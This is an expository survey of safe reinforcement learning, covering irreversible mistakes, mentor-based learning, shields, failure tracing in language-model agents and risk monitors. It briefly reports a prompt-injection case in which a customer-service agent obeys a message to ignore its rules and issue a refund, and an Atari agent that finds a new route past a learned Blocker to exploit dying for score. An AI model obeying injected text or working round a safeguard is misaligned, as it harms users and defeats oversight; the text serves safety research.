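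Trial and error gives no protection against the first irreversible mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. If it guesses wrong, it learns which action was bad but can no longer use that knowledge. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states more generally that no algorithm can guarantee to avoid such traps in an arbitrary environment.

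Exploring more thoroughly increases the danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) covers agents that are certain to eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something that has always failed might work later. The paper proves that, for these agents, every event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

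The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and it concerns agents that rule out no computable environment in advance. A language model trained on warnings about `rm -rf` starts with more information than such an agent. But that information has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own trials, and Cohen and colleagues propose a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to the mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less.

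### Asking a mentor for help

Mentee has to weigh up a vast range of possible environments, which is impractical. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues replaced this with a measure of how similar two situations are. The agent faces T rounds. In each, it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the chance of avoiding it throughout:

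μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

This is much stricter than an average, because even if every round is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 5,000 rounds without a failure is below 1%. The agent never observes μ, so it learns only from the mentor, not from its own mistakes.

The main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then:

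| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

For example, if L is 0.01 per metre and the agent uses advice the mentor gave for a spot two metres away, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most 0.02.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent that asks its mentor for advice in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the range of situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, with no pattern from one section to the next, so the agent can't use advice about one section to choose an action in another. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. But an agent that has asked about few of the sections guesses wrong in about half a million rounds, and its chance of avoiding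 catastrophe falls to about four in a million.

The agent can do better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple family, such as "stop when an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance". Formally, the family must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which it can produce every possible combination of actions. The situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. (A stricter condition on the family removes this second requirement.)

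The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually draws one at random according to the weights. Before taking that policy's action, the agent checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor what to do. It also occasionally asks at random and lowers the weights of policies whose action differs from the mentor's answer.

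As a result, the agent makes few mistakes and each carries little risk. When a single number describes the situation, the number of mistakes over T rounds grows roughly as T^(1/3), while the risk from each shrinks as T^(−2/3). Over a million rounds, the agent would make about 100 mistakes, each adding 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of 0.01. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which could make the total several times larger. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor will be careless too.

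The 2025 sequel extends the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions have lasting consequences. It compares the agent with the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven loses reward in every later round. As T grows, the average loss per round approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help. The table shows how slowly that share falls, again omitting constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

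| n | 2024 bound, a million rounds | 2025 bound, a million rounds | 2025 bound, a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 39% |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 bound doesn't reach 1% until 10⁴⁴ rounds, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask less often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure similarity perfectly. Recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

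### Learning to recognise a dead end

A practical system has to learn when to ask a person for help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presented PAINT, a method for agents that get stuck. The paper called a state irreversible if the agent couldn't get out of it without a person, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. This is much milder than irreparable harm, since the person can pick the object up.

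PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether the agent can still recover. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent requests a reset, and the person who provides it also labels recent states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so PAINT uses binary search to find where the irreversible states begin. For a run of 1,000 states, this takes about ten labels.

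PAINT also teaches the agent to avoid dead ends by assigning the value (R − ε)/(1 − γ) to actions that lead to them, where R is the lowest reward in the task, ε is a small extra penalty and γ is the discount factor. This is the discounted total the agent would collect if it received slightly less than the worst reward at every step forever. With R − ε = −1 and γ = 0.99, the value is −100.

In a simulated maze with trenches, PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. On two object-handling tasks, it needed 80 and 124 resets, about one for every 25,000 steps. PAINT needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods. However, the maze classifier was overcautious and marked everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. This helped the agent by narrowing its search, but would be a handicap if the goal moved.

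PAINT has the agent ask for help after it gets stuck, and the agent needs examples of being stuck before it can recognise that state. This is acceptable if the agent drops a mug, but if it starts a fire, the request would come too late.

### Exploring while staying recoverable

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) try to keep the agent out of every state from which it can no longer avoid failure. Viability theory, which they draw on, calls such states non-viable. For example, a car speeding towards a wall may be undamaged but already in a non-viable state, because it is too late to brake.

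Their method first trains a safety policy in simulation, with episodes that can start from any state. This policy learns to return the agent to a stable condition, and its critics estimate how many steps the return will take and how close the agent will come to failure. A second policy then learns to reach goals. If the estimated return becomes too long or too risky, the safety policy takes over until the danger has passed. The estimates average only the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, because an average of all outcomes could look good despite a serious risk.

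Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone. The cart made at most 27 mistakes over 500,000 steps of exploration, and the drone made at most 7 over a million steps. Some runs had no mistakes. Because it was more cautious, the cart reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a standard method that ignored safety.

The switching thresholds had a large effect. With the cart, the safety policy took over when the estimated return exceeded 70 steps and handed back control when it fell below 30. Setting both thresholds to 30 eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart reached few goals. Setting both to 70 led to many more mistakes. For the drone, equal thresholds were safest. Developers therefore can't just copy the settings from one machine to another, and finding the right ones may cause failures.

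The quality of the safety policy also mattered. One of the four trained for the cart allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. Every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken control, which means the switch came too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed widely beforehand, a sign that the first phase had covered those states poorly.

The mistake counts also leave out the first phase, which lasted 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone. The method moves failures into this earlier phase, where they do no harm, and its success depends on how well that phase matches the next one. Both phases ran in simulation, so we don't know from these experiments how well the safety policy would work on a real drone.

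### When an agent should not learn from its own mistakes

Sometimes an agent has no mentor and no safety policy. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let such an agent abstain, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation, so at distance D the agent can't lose more than L × D.

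The algorithm abstains whenever D is greater than about ln T. When D is smaller, it divides the situations into small cells and acts in each cell until it finds that acting there does harm, after which it always abstains in that cell. With a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so the agent learns from mistakes that each do at most about 14L of harm, and abstains where a mistake could do more.

If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss per round approaches zero. Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They further show that if every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee good results, and the agent should always abstain.

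This is difficult to apply to real machines for two reasons. First, abstaining must be safe, but in the cart and drone tasks doing nothing leads to failure. Second, the permitted loss grows with T, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for it. That makes sense for money, but a robot's longer service life doesn't make an injury acceptable.

A fixed budget avoids the second difficulty. Let h be the most harm one failure could do, k the number of failures the lesson needs, and B the total harm the developers and everyone at risk are prepared to accept. The agent may learn from its own failures only if:

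k × h ≤ B

An agent should not learn from its own mistakes if the harm from one failure, h, is greater than the harm budget, B, or if nobody can put a limit on h. Suppose a robot does $5 of damage each time it spills a bucket. With a budget of $1,000, it can afford the 100 spills needed to measure the risk. If 50 robots each learned the same lesson separately, the damage would cost $25,000, so they would have to share what they learn. If an agent deletes files on a user's computer without a backup, nobody knows what the files are worth, so it should not learn about deletion there by making mistakes.

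In such cases, developers can move the failures to a sandbox or simulator, where h is small, provided the hazard works the same way there. If they can't reproduce the hazard, the agent has to rely on a mentor or records of past accidents, and abstain where abstaining is safe. If none of these options is available, the agent should not do the task.

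## Recording a mistake, finding its cause and blocking a repeat

An agent that has used part of its failure budget on a mistake should at least not repeat that mistake. The simplest way to prevent a repeat is to record the harmful action and forbid it from then on. But the action to record is often one the agent took earlier, before its last action preceding the harm.

### Why the last action is often not the mistake

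Suppose a cleaning robot drives over the edge at the top of a staircase. On the way down it can turn its wheels forwards or backwards, but it reaches the bottom either way. Shperberg and colleagues describe this kind of situation as a chain of states in which the agent has two possible actions:

s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → … → sₙ

Both actions lead from each state to the next, and sₙ is unsafe. The damage happens on the step from sₙ₋₁ to sₙ, but the mistake was the action that took the agent to s₁, because from there it can't avoid sₙ. That makes s₁ a non-viable state, or a "dead-end" in the terms of *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021).

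An agent that blames its last action can have many more accidents before it finds the cause. In a chain of ten states, it will forbid one action in s₉ after its first accident and the other after its second. Only then can it conclude that it should avoid s₉, and start on s₈. It needs 18 accidents to work back through the chain and a 19th to forbid the action that leads to s₁. One accident would have been enough if it had identified the cause straight away. The cause is even harder to find when chance is involved, because the same action may cause harm only some of the time.

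Shperberg and colleagues suggest two remedies. If developers have a simulator, they can run the failed trajectory backwards to find the action that made the harm unavoidable. If accidents are rare enough, experts can investigate each one, as they already do for aircraft and self-driving cars. Ideally, an investigation produces a rule that covers a whole family of mistakes, such as keeping a certain distance from any staircase. The experiments used neither remedy. Instead, the agent received a label marking each action as catastrophic or not.

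### A shield built from past mistakes

Let T be the table of catastrophic state-action pairs recorded so far. The shield S is then:

S(s,a) = 0 if (s,a) is in T, and 1 otherwise

If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses action a in state s, the shielded policy is:

shielded π(a|s) = π(a|s) × S(s,a) / Z

Z = the sum of π(a′|s) × S(s,a′) over all actions a′

Multiplying by S removes the forbidden actions, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. For example, a robot next to an outlet might mop with probability 0.6, use a dry cloth with probability 0.3 and move on with probability 0.1. Once the table forbids mopping there, Z is 0.4, and the probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. If the table forbids every action in a state, the agent takes a default action chosen by its designers, such as stopping.

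A table entry blocks the action even when the agent is exploring at random or its neural network has forgotten the accident.

Shperberg and colleagues also discuss a learned shield, in which a classifier trained on the recorded mistakes predicts whether a new state-action pair is catastrophic. They discuss a hybrid of the two shields as well.

| Shield | False alarms | Repeated mistakes | New mistakes |
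|---|---|---|---|
| Table | None, if every recorded mistake was real | None | Not recognised |
| Learned classifier | Possible | Possible | May recognise those that resemble old ones |
| Hybrid | Possible, because of the classifier | None, because of the table | May recognise those that resemble old ones |

The table grows with every mistake. To save memory, designers can use a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never lets a recorded mistake through but sometimes blocks a safe action. They can also delete entries that rarely come up, though the agent could then repeat those mistakes. The table is also of little use when states are continuous, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same position at the same speed.

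### The LavaGrid experiments

Shperberg and colleagues added the table to PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and called the result ShieldPPO. They tested it in LavaGrid, a small simulated world in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The grid was safe in about 94% of episodes. In the others, lava covered one or more tiles, most often along the best route. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1000 for stepping into lava, which also ended the episode.

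The agent could not see the lava and received only a code for the current layout, so nothing it learned about one layout applied to another. Each layout stood for a different kind of rare event, such as a dog running into the road or a patch of ice. This design suits a table well, because the ability to generalise gives other methods no advantage.

The experimenters ran each algorithm five times and averaged the results. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only algorithm to converge reliably on the best policy. Every other algorithm repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. CPO, which limits expected cost, found a fairly good policy. Ordinary PPO and both versions of WCSAC, a method that tries to avoid the worst outcomes, mostly learned to stand still.

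The rewards help to explain why WCSAC made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO but didn't do the task. An agent that reaches the goal in 99% of episodes and steps into lava in the other 1% earns 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1000 = −0.1 on average, ignoring the small rewards for other steps. An agent that keeps repeating its mistakes may therefore do better by not moving at all.

A table is also easy to share. In another experiment, ten agents each faced their own sequence of layouts. With one shared table, they converged on the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group. This is roughly what we would expect if each agent learned from the accidents of all ten. However, a wrong entry from one agent would also restrict all the others.

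The table also carried over between tasks. When the goal could be in any of three corners, all the other algorithms learned to stand still, while ShieldPPO found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average.

These results depend on three strong assumptions, which Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge:

- The environment is discrete, so the agent can return to exactly the same state.
- The catastrophic pairs are few enough to store in memory.
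- The agent can tell which action was catastrophic as soon as it takes it.

The last assumption removes the problem of the staircase altogether. In LavaGrid, the harmful action and the mistake are the same step.

### Shields that look ahead

A table also works poorly for accidents that depend on chance. If a robot slips once on a floor that is nearly always safe, the table forbids that floor forever. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent counts how often each action leads to each outcome and uses the counts to estimate probabilities. The shield allows an action only if the agent can then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the designers accept. If no action meets this standard, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as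 safe.

With little data, the estimates are ranges. Suppose an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield is safer at first, but it may keep the agent from collecting the data that would show the action is acceptable.

This shield can block the action that leads to the top of the chain if h is long enough to reach the bottom, without anyone having to trace the accident backwards. But designers must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a complete model of a similar lava world and calculates the risk of every action before training, so the agent doesn't have to make a mistake first. ShieldPPO needs much less advance knowledge, but the agent has to make each mistake once.

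### Tracing the failures of language-model agents

A language-model agent's state is a long text that rarely recurs word for word, so a table of exact pairs would seldom apply. The cause of a failure can also lie far back in the trajectory. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

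*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and the first error appeared at step 23, when it ran `git add`. Forbidding `git add` would have been pointless, because that command didn't cause the failure.

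People also find it hard to agree on the cause. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had students mark the earliest decisive error in long failed runs. This error came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run. Two students marking the same run chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time. The best automatic method matched the final human answer in 24.1% of runs.

Developers can rerun the record instead of reading it. Shah's method keeps everything before a given step, lets the agent choose that step again many times, and checks how often the outcome changes. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, which can make an irrelevant early step look important. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. If two steps cause a failure only in combination, a second calculation divides the blame between them.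 In an artificial example with a known answer, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about 0 to an irrelevant third step. Shah validated the method only on such artificial examples, and it doesn't cover real tools with lasting effects.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted 47 failed runs of real programming tasks from many intermediate points and measured how often the agent went on to succeed from each. They then compared the results with the judgments of four AI models that had read the transcripts and picked the step to blame for each failure. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers identified the step at which the chance of success fell most. The chance of success did not fall at all at 64 of the 95 blamed steps they tested.

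Reaching this accuracy took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, and about a quarter of the runs could not be reproduced exactly. In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no single step was to blame. The largest drop usually occurred while the agent was only reading something. It seems to have misinterpreted what it read, which a shield that blocks actions can't prevent.

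*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a suspect step with a corrected one to see if the run then succeeds. This repaired 42.7% of failed runs, although on three of the four benchmarks a model predicted the outcome and the task was not rerun. If nobody can rerun the task, a user's complaint can help find the cause. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the complaint and classifies earlier steps by whether they introduced the error, passed it on or only exposed it.

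These studies mostly concern failed tasks rather than harm. *ATBench* (2026) reports that even strong commercial models identified the source of the risk in unsafe runs only 33.6% of the time, and the way the agent failed 13.5% of the time. They were much better at recognising that a run was unsafe.

### SafetyDrift: estimating how close an agent is to harm

Sometimes no single step is wrong. An agent may read customer records, save them to a file and email a summary to a team, and together these steps leak private data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, therefore track how much risk has built up over a run. After each step they record three things:

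- the most sensitive data the agent has seen, on a five-level scale from none to passwords and other credentials
- the most powerful tool it has used, on a four-level scale from reading files to using the network
- whether its actions are fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible.

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels. For example, an agent that has only seen credentials is at "elevated" risk. If it has also used the network irreversibly, such as by sending an email, its level is permanently "violated" because the action can't be undone.

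Dhodapkar and Pishori treat a run as a Markov chain, which means that the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and programming tasks, and estimated these probabilities from 285 of the runs:

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
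| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

An agent at the mild level has about a 24% chance of committing a violation within two steps (0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07). The three terms are the chances that it commits one on the first step, stays at mild and commits one on the second, or moves to the elevated level and commits one on the second. Within five steps, the chance of a violation is 46%.

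The risk depends heavily on the task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, and an agent at the elevated level had a 97% chance. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a "point of no return" if the chance is above 85%. Unlike the states in the staircase example, these points of no return are only predictions about an unsupervised agent, and a person could still stop the email.

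A monitor that uses separate probabilities for each kind of task detected 94.7% of violations in 72 test runs, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

However, much of the monitor's success may come from identifying the type of task. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task from the start would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%), with false alarms in 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). That rule does about as well as the monitor, so the test doesn't show that following the agent's steps improves detection.

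The labels are also crude because they depend mainly on which tools and files the agent used. An agent that removed all private details before sending an email could still be labeled as having leaked them.

### AutoSpec: turning labelled runs into rules

A monitor like SafetyDrift can warn that harm is likely but doesn't specify which actions to forbid. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns rules that do. Separate software enforces the rules, so they don't rely on the agent remembering and obeying a note. People only have to label each complete run as safe or unsafe, not find the action that caused the harm.

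AutoSpec begins with rules written by experts and a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no tests for each domain, such as whether an action deletes files or reads passwords. It applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the errors, both safe runs that the rules flagged and unsafe runs that they missed. A logic-based learning program then looks for the smallest combination of tests that separates the missed runs from the false alarms. AutoSpec uses this result to propose changes, such as adding a condition, an exception or an alternative, and keeps the change that improves the rules most. It repeats the process until no change helps or it reaches a set limit.

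For example, suppose the original rule flags every network call. It produces false alarms for nine harmless scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads software, so AutoSpec adds an exception. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords through a kind of connection the network test doesn't detect, so AutoSpec adds an alternative:

unsafe if (network call and not package manager) or (reads passwords and contacts an outside computer)

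Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of agents executing code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of flagged runs that were unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that the rules flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Domain and rules | False alarms | Missed unsafe runs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
| Code, AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
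| Household robot, expert rules | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Household robot, AutoSpec | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The expert rules were too strict for code and too lax for robots, and AutoSpec corrected both. Removing the logic-based search lowered AutoSpec's F1 from 0.98 to 0.20 on the code runs it had learned from.

The robot scores are probably too favourable. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on separate test data, but the scores cover all 52 unsafe robot runs in the dataset, so AutoSpec must have learned from some of the runs it was tested on. In a cleaner test, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and was tested on the other 30%. F1 on the new runs was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, and the rules missed about one in nine unsafe robot runs.

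A good score also doesn't guarantee that a rule would prevent harm. A run counts as correctly flagged if a rule applies to any of its steps, even one that comes after the damage. This matters little for the code runs, which averaged 1.4 recorded events, but more for the robot runs, which averaged 5.1. AutoSpec can also only combine tests already in its library, so if none of them detects a new danger, someone has to write one that does.

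AutoSpec also lacks the guarantee that ShieldPPO's table provides. It chooses rule changes by their overall score, so it can accept one that allows a known mistake, and its final robot rules still missed three unsafe runs. Developers who want to rule out exact repeats could keep a list of forbidden commands alongside the learned rules, much like the hybrid shield that Shperberg and colleagues proposed.

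## Predicting danger from past failures and steering away from it

An agent needs an estimate of how dangerous each situation is to apply past failures to situations that no list of forbidden actions covers. A penalty lowers the estimated value of the action that caused the harm and, in a neural network, of similar actions too. This seems to provide such an estimate, but the effect tends to wear off in practice.

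### Why agents forget a danger they have learned to avoid

Even choosing the size of a penalty is difficult. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a penalty high enough to stop a robot from being reckless can discourage it from exploring. A well-chosen penalty still fails if the network stops training on it.

A deep Q-network learns from small random samples of past steps, which are stored in a replay buffer. Suppose a robot has 100 accidents in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards. If the buffer holds only the latest million steps, the last accident drops out a million steps after it happened. If the buffer holds every step, accidents make up one step in 100,000 by the time the robot has taken ten million. A sample of 32 steps then includes an accident in about one of every 3,000 updates, and the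 other updates train the same weights only on steps without accidents.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton and colleagues used a simple game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate the problem. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by about 0.01 at a time. Each step earns a reward equal to the position, so rewards are highest near the top, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the game ends. The agent only has to learn to move right below a certain point and left above it. A deep Q-network soon learned a good policy, but with further training it began always moving right.

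### Intrinsic fear

One method gives the agent a second network, F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the k states before it go into a danger buffer, and earlier states from the same attempt go into a safe buffer. Each training batch for F takes half its states from each buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep all the states leading up to them, so these states remain half of F's training data however long the agent goes without another catastrophe.

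The agent then subtracts this "intrinsic fear" when it updates its estimate of an action's value:

target for Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

(The paper's equation omits the discount γ here.) The fear factor λ scales the penalty. In Adventure Seeker it was 40, so if F is 0.9 at position 0.97, a step to that position brings a reward of 0.97 and a penalty of 36. The agent is therefore penalized for approaching the edge, even if it doesn't fall.

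All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the results depended on k. With a small k, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the agents that kept failing, F rose only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A k of 20 gave earlier warning. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the ordinary Q-network its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model. This did not help, which suggests the agent also needed a warning before the catastrophe.

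Intrinsic fear was also tested on three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe. It increased the score in all three. In Asteroids it also reduced the number of deaths, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before, perhaps because it was sacrificing lives to score more points. It could do this because intrinsic fear penalizes danger but doesn't forbid it.

Fear can also reduce the agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy visits danger states with probability at most ε, Lipton and colleagues prove that fear lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε = 0.01 and the λ of 0.5 used for Atari, the loss is at most 0.005. With a λ of 40, it could be as much as 0.4, a large part of the available reward. The method therefore suits tasks in which a good policy rarely needs to go near the hazard. It would be harder to use on their own example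 of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave.

### Blocking the action

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues had a person block an agent's catastrophic actions. The person watched every frame of an Atari game for about four and a half hours, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers used the person's decisions to train a "Blocker", a network that took over for the next 12 to 24 hours. They set it to block some safe actions rather than risk letting a catastrophic one through.

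Each game had its own catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

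For comparison, another agent received the penalties but was free to cause catastrophes once the person had stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth causing. It still kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, forgetting was the likely reason, as the blocked agent's average number of attempted catastrophes per game shows:

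| How the agent chose its actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when it was neither learning nor choosing actions at random. While it was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even after it had mastered the game.

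The Blocker therefore has to stay in place and withstand an agent that may gain from getting past it. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote chasing it. The Blocker didn't recognise the danger, presumably because this position looked so different from other positions. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

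Labelling took far longer than that. They estimate the time a person has to spend watching as:

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed

Failures are much faster to collect early, while the agent is still bad at avoiding them. In Pong, the agent initially attempted the catastrophe once every 166 frames, so at 0.8 seconds per frame, collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 111 days.

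### Estimating risk several steps ahead

*Trial without Error* deliberately used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. A robot that might fall down a staircase needs an earlier warning. A safety critic can provide one by estimating future harm the way Q-learning estimates future reward.

Let c be 1 if the agent fails at the current step and 0 if it does not, and suppose that a failure ends the attempt. The risk of an action is the risk of failing now plus, if the agent doesn't fail now, the discounted risk of failing later:

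Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × average of Q_risk(s′,a′)

The average is over the possible next states and the actions the policy might take in them. If γ_risk is 1, the result is the probability that the agent will ever fail.

Suppose a robot considers reaching past a glass. The movement causes no immediate failure, so c = 0, but it leaves the arm in a position where the risk is 0.5. With γ_risk = 0.9:

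Q_risk = 0 + 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

If the designers set a limit of 0.3, the robot should not make this movement. A detour to a state with a risk of 0.2 scores 0.18, so it is acceptable.

The discount γ_risk also determines how early the warning comes. At 0.9, a failure certain to happen in k steps has an estimated risk of 0.9^k, which is 0.31 for 11 steps and 0.28 for 12. With a limit of 0.3, the critic therefore can't block any action more than 11 steps before a failure, even a certain one. If the robot has to turn back 20 steps before the failure to avoid it, the warning comes too late, as it did for the cart with a small k. Raising γ_risk to 0.99 extends the range to 119 steps.

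The agent trains the critic on recorded steps, moving each estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation. With repeated updates, the predicted danger spreads back from the accident to the actions before it. The agent can therefore learn that the top of the staircase is dangerous without falling again from each step below it. However, the records limit how accurate the estimates can be. The estimates also depend on what the policy does next, because an action may be dangerous only if the agent doesn't brake promptly afterwards.

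### Three early ways to use the estimate

In 2020 and 2021, researchers tried three ways of acting on a warning of danger. These methods are no longer current, but later robot systems still use parts of them.

The simplest way to steer away from predicted danger is to reject risky actions. *Learning to be Safe*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, does this with a method called SQRL. The agent first trains its policy and safety critic on an easier or safer task, where failures are tolerable, and then moves to the real task. There it samples several actions, discards those whose risk the safety critic estimates to be above the limit, and chooses among the rest. If all of them exceed the limit, it takes the least risky one.

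In one simulated task, an agent using SQRL had to reach a goal while moving unsteadily. A narrow bridge between two lava pits led straight to the goal, and a longer path went round the pits. The agent fell in about 1% of attempts while learning. With a limit of 0.05 it took the longer path, and with a limit of 0.2 it took the bridge. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4 while falling about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as one without a critic.

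SQRL also comes with a proof that the agent stays within the risk limit as it learns. The proof assumes that the critic is perfect, that pre-training covered every state and action the agent will meet, and that a safe action is always available. Srinivasan and colleagues did not make these assumptions in their experiments, and at least the second would be false for a robot in an unfamiliar room.

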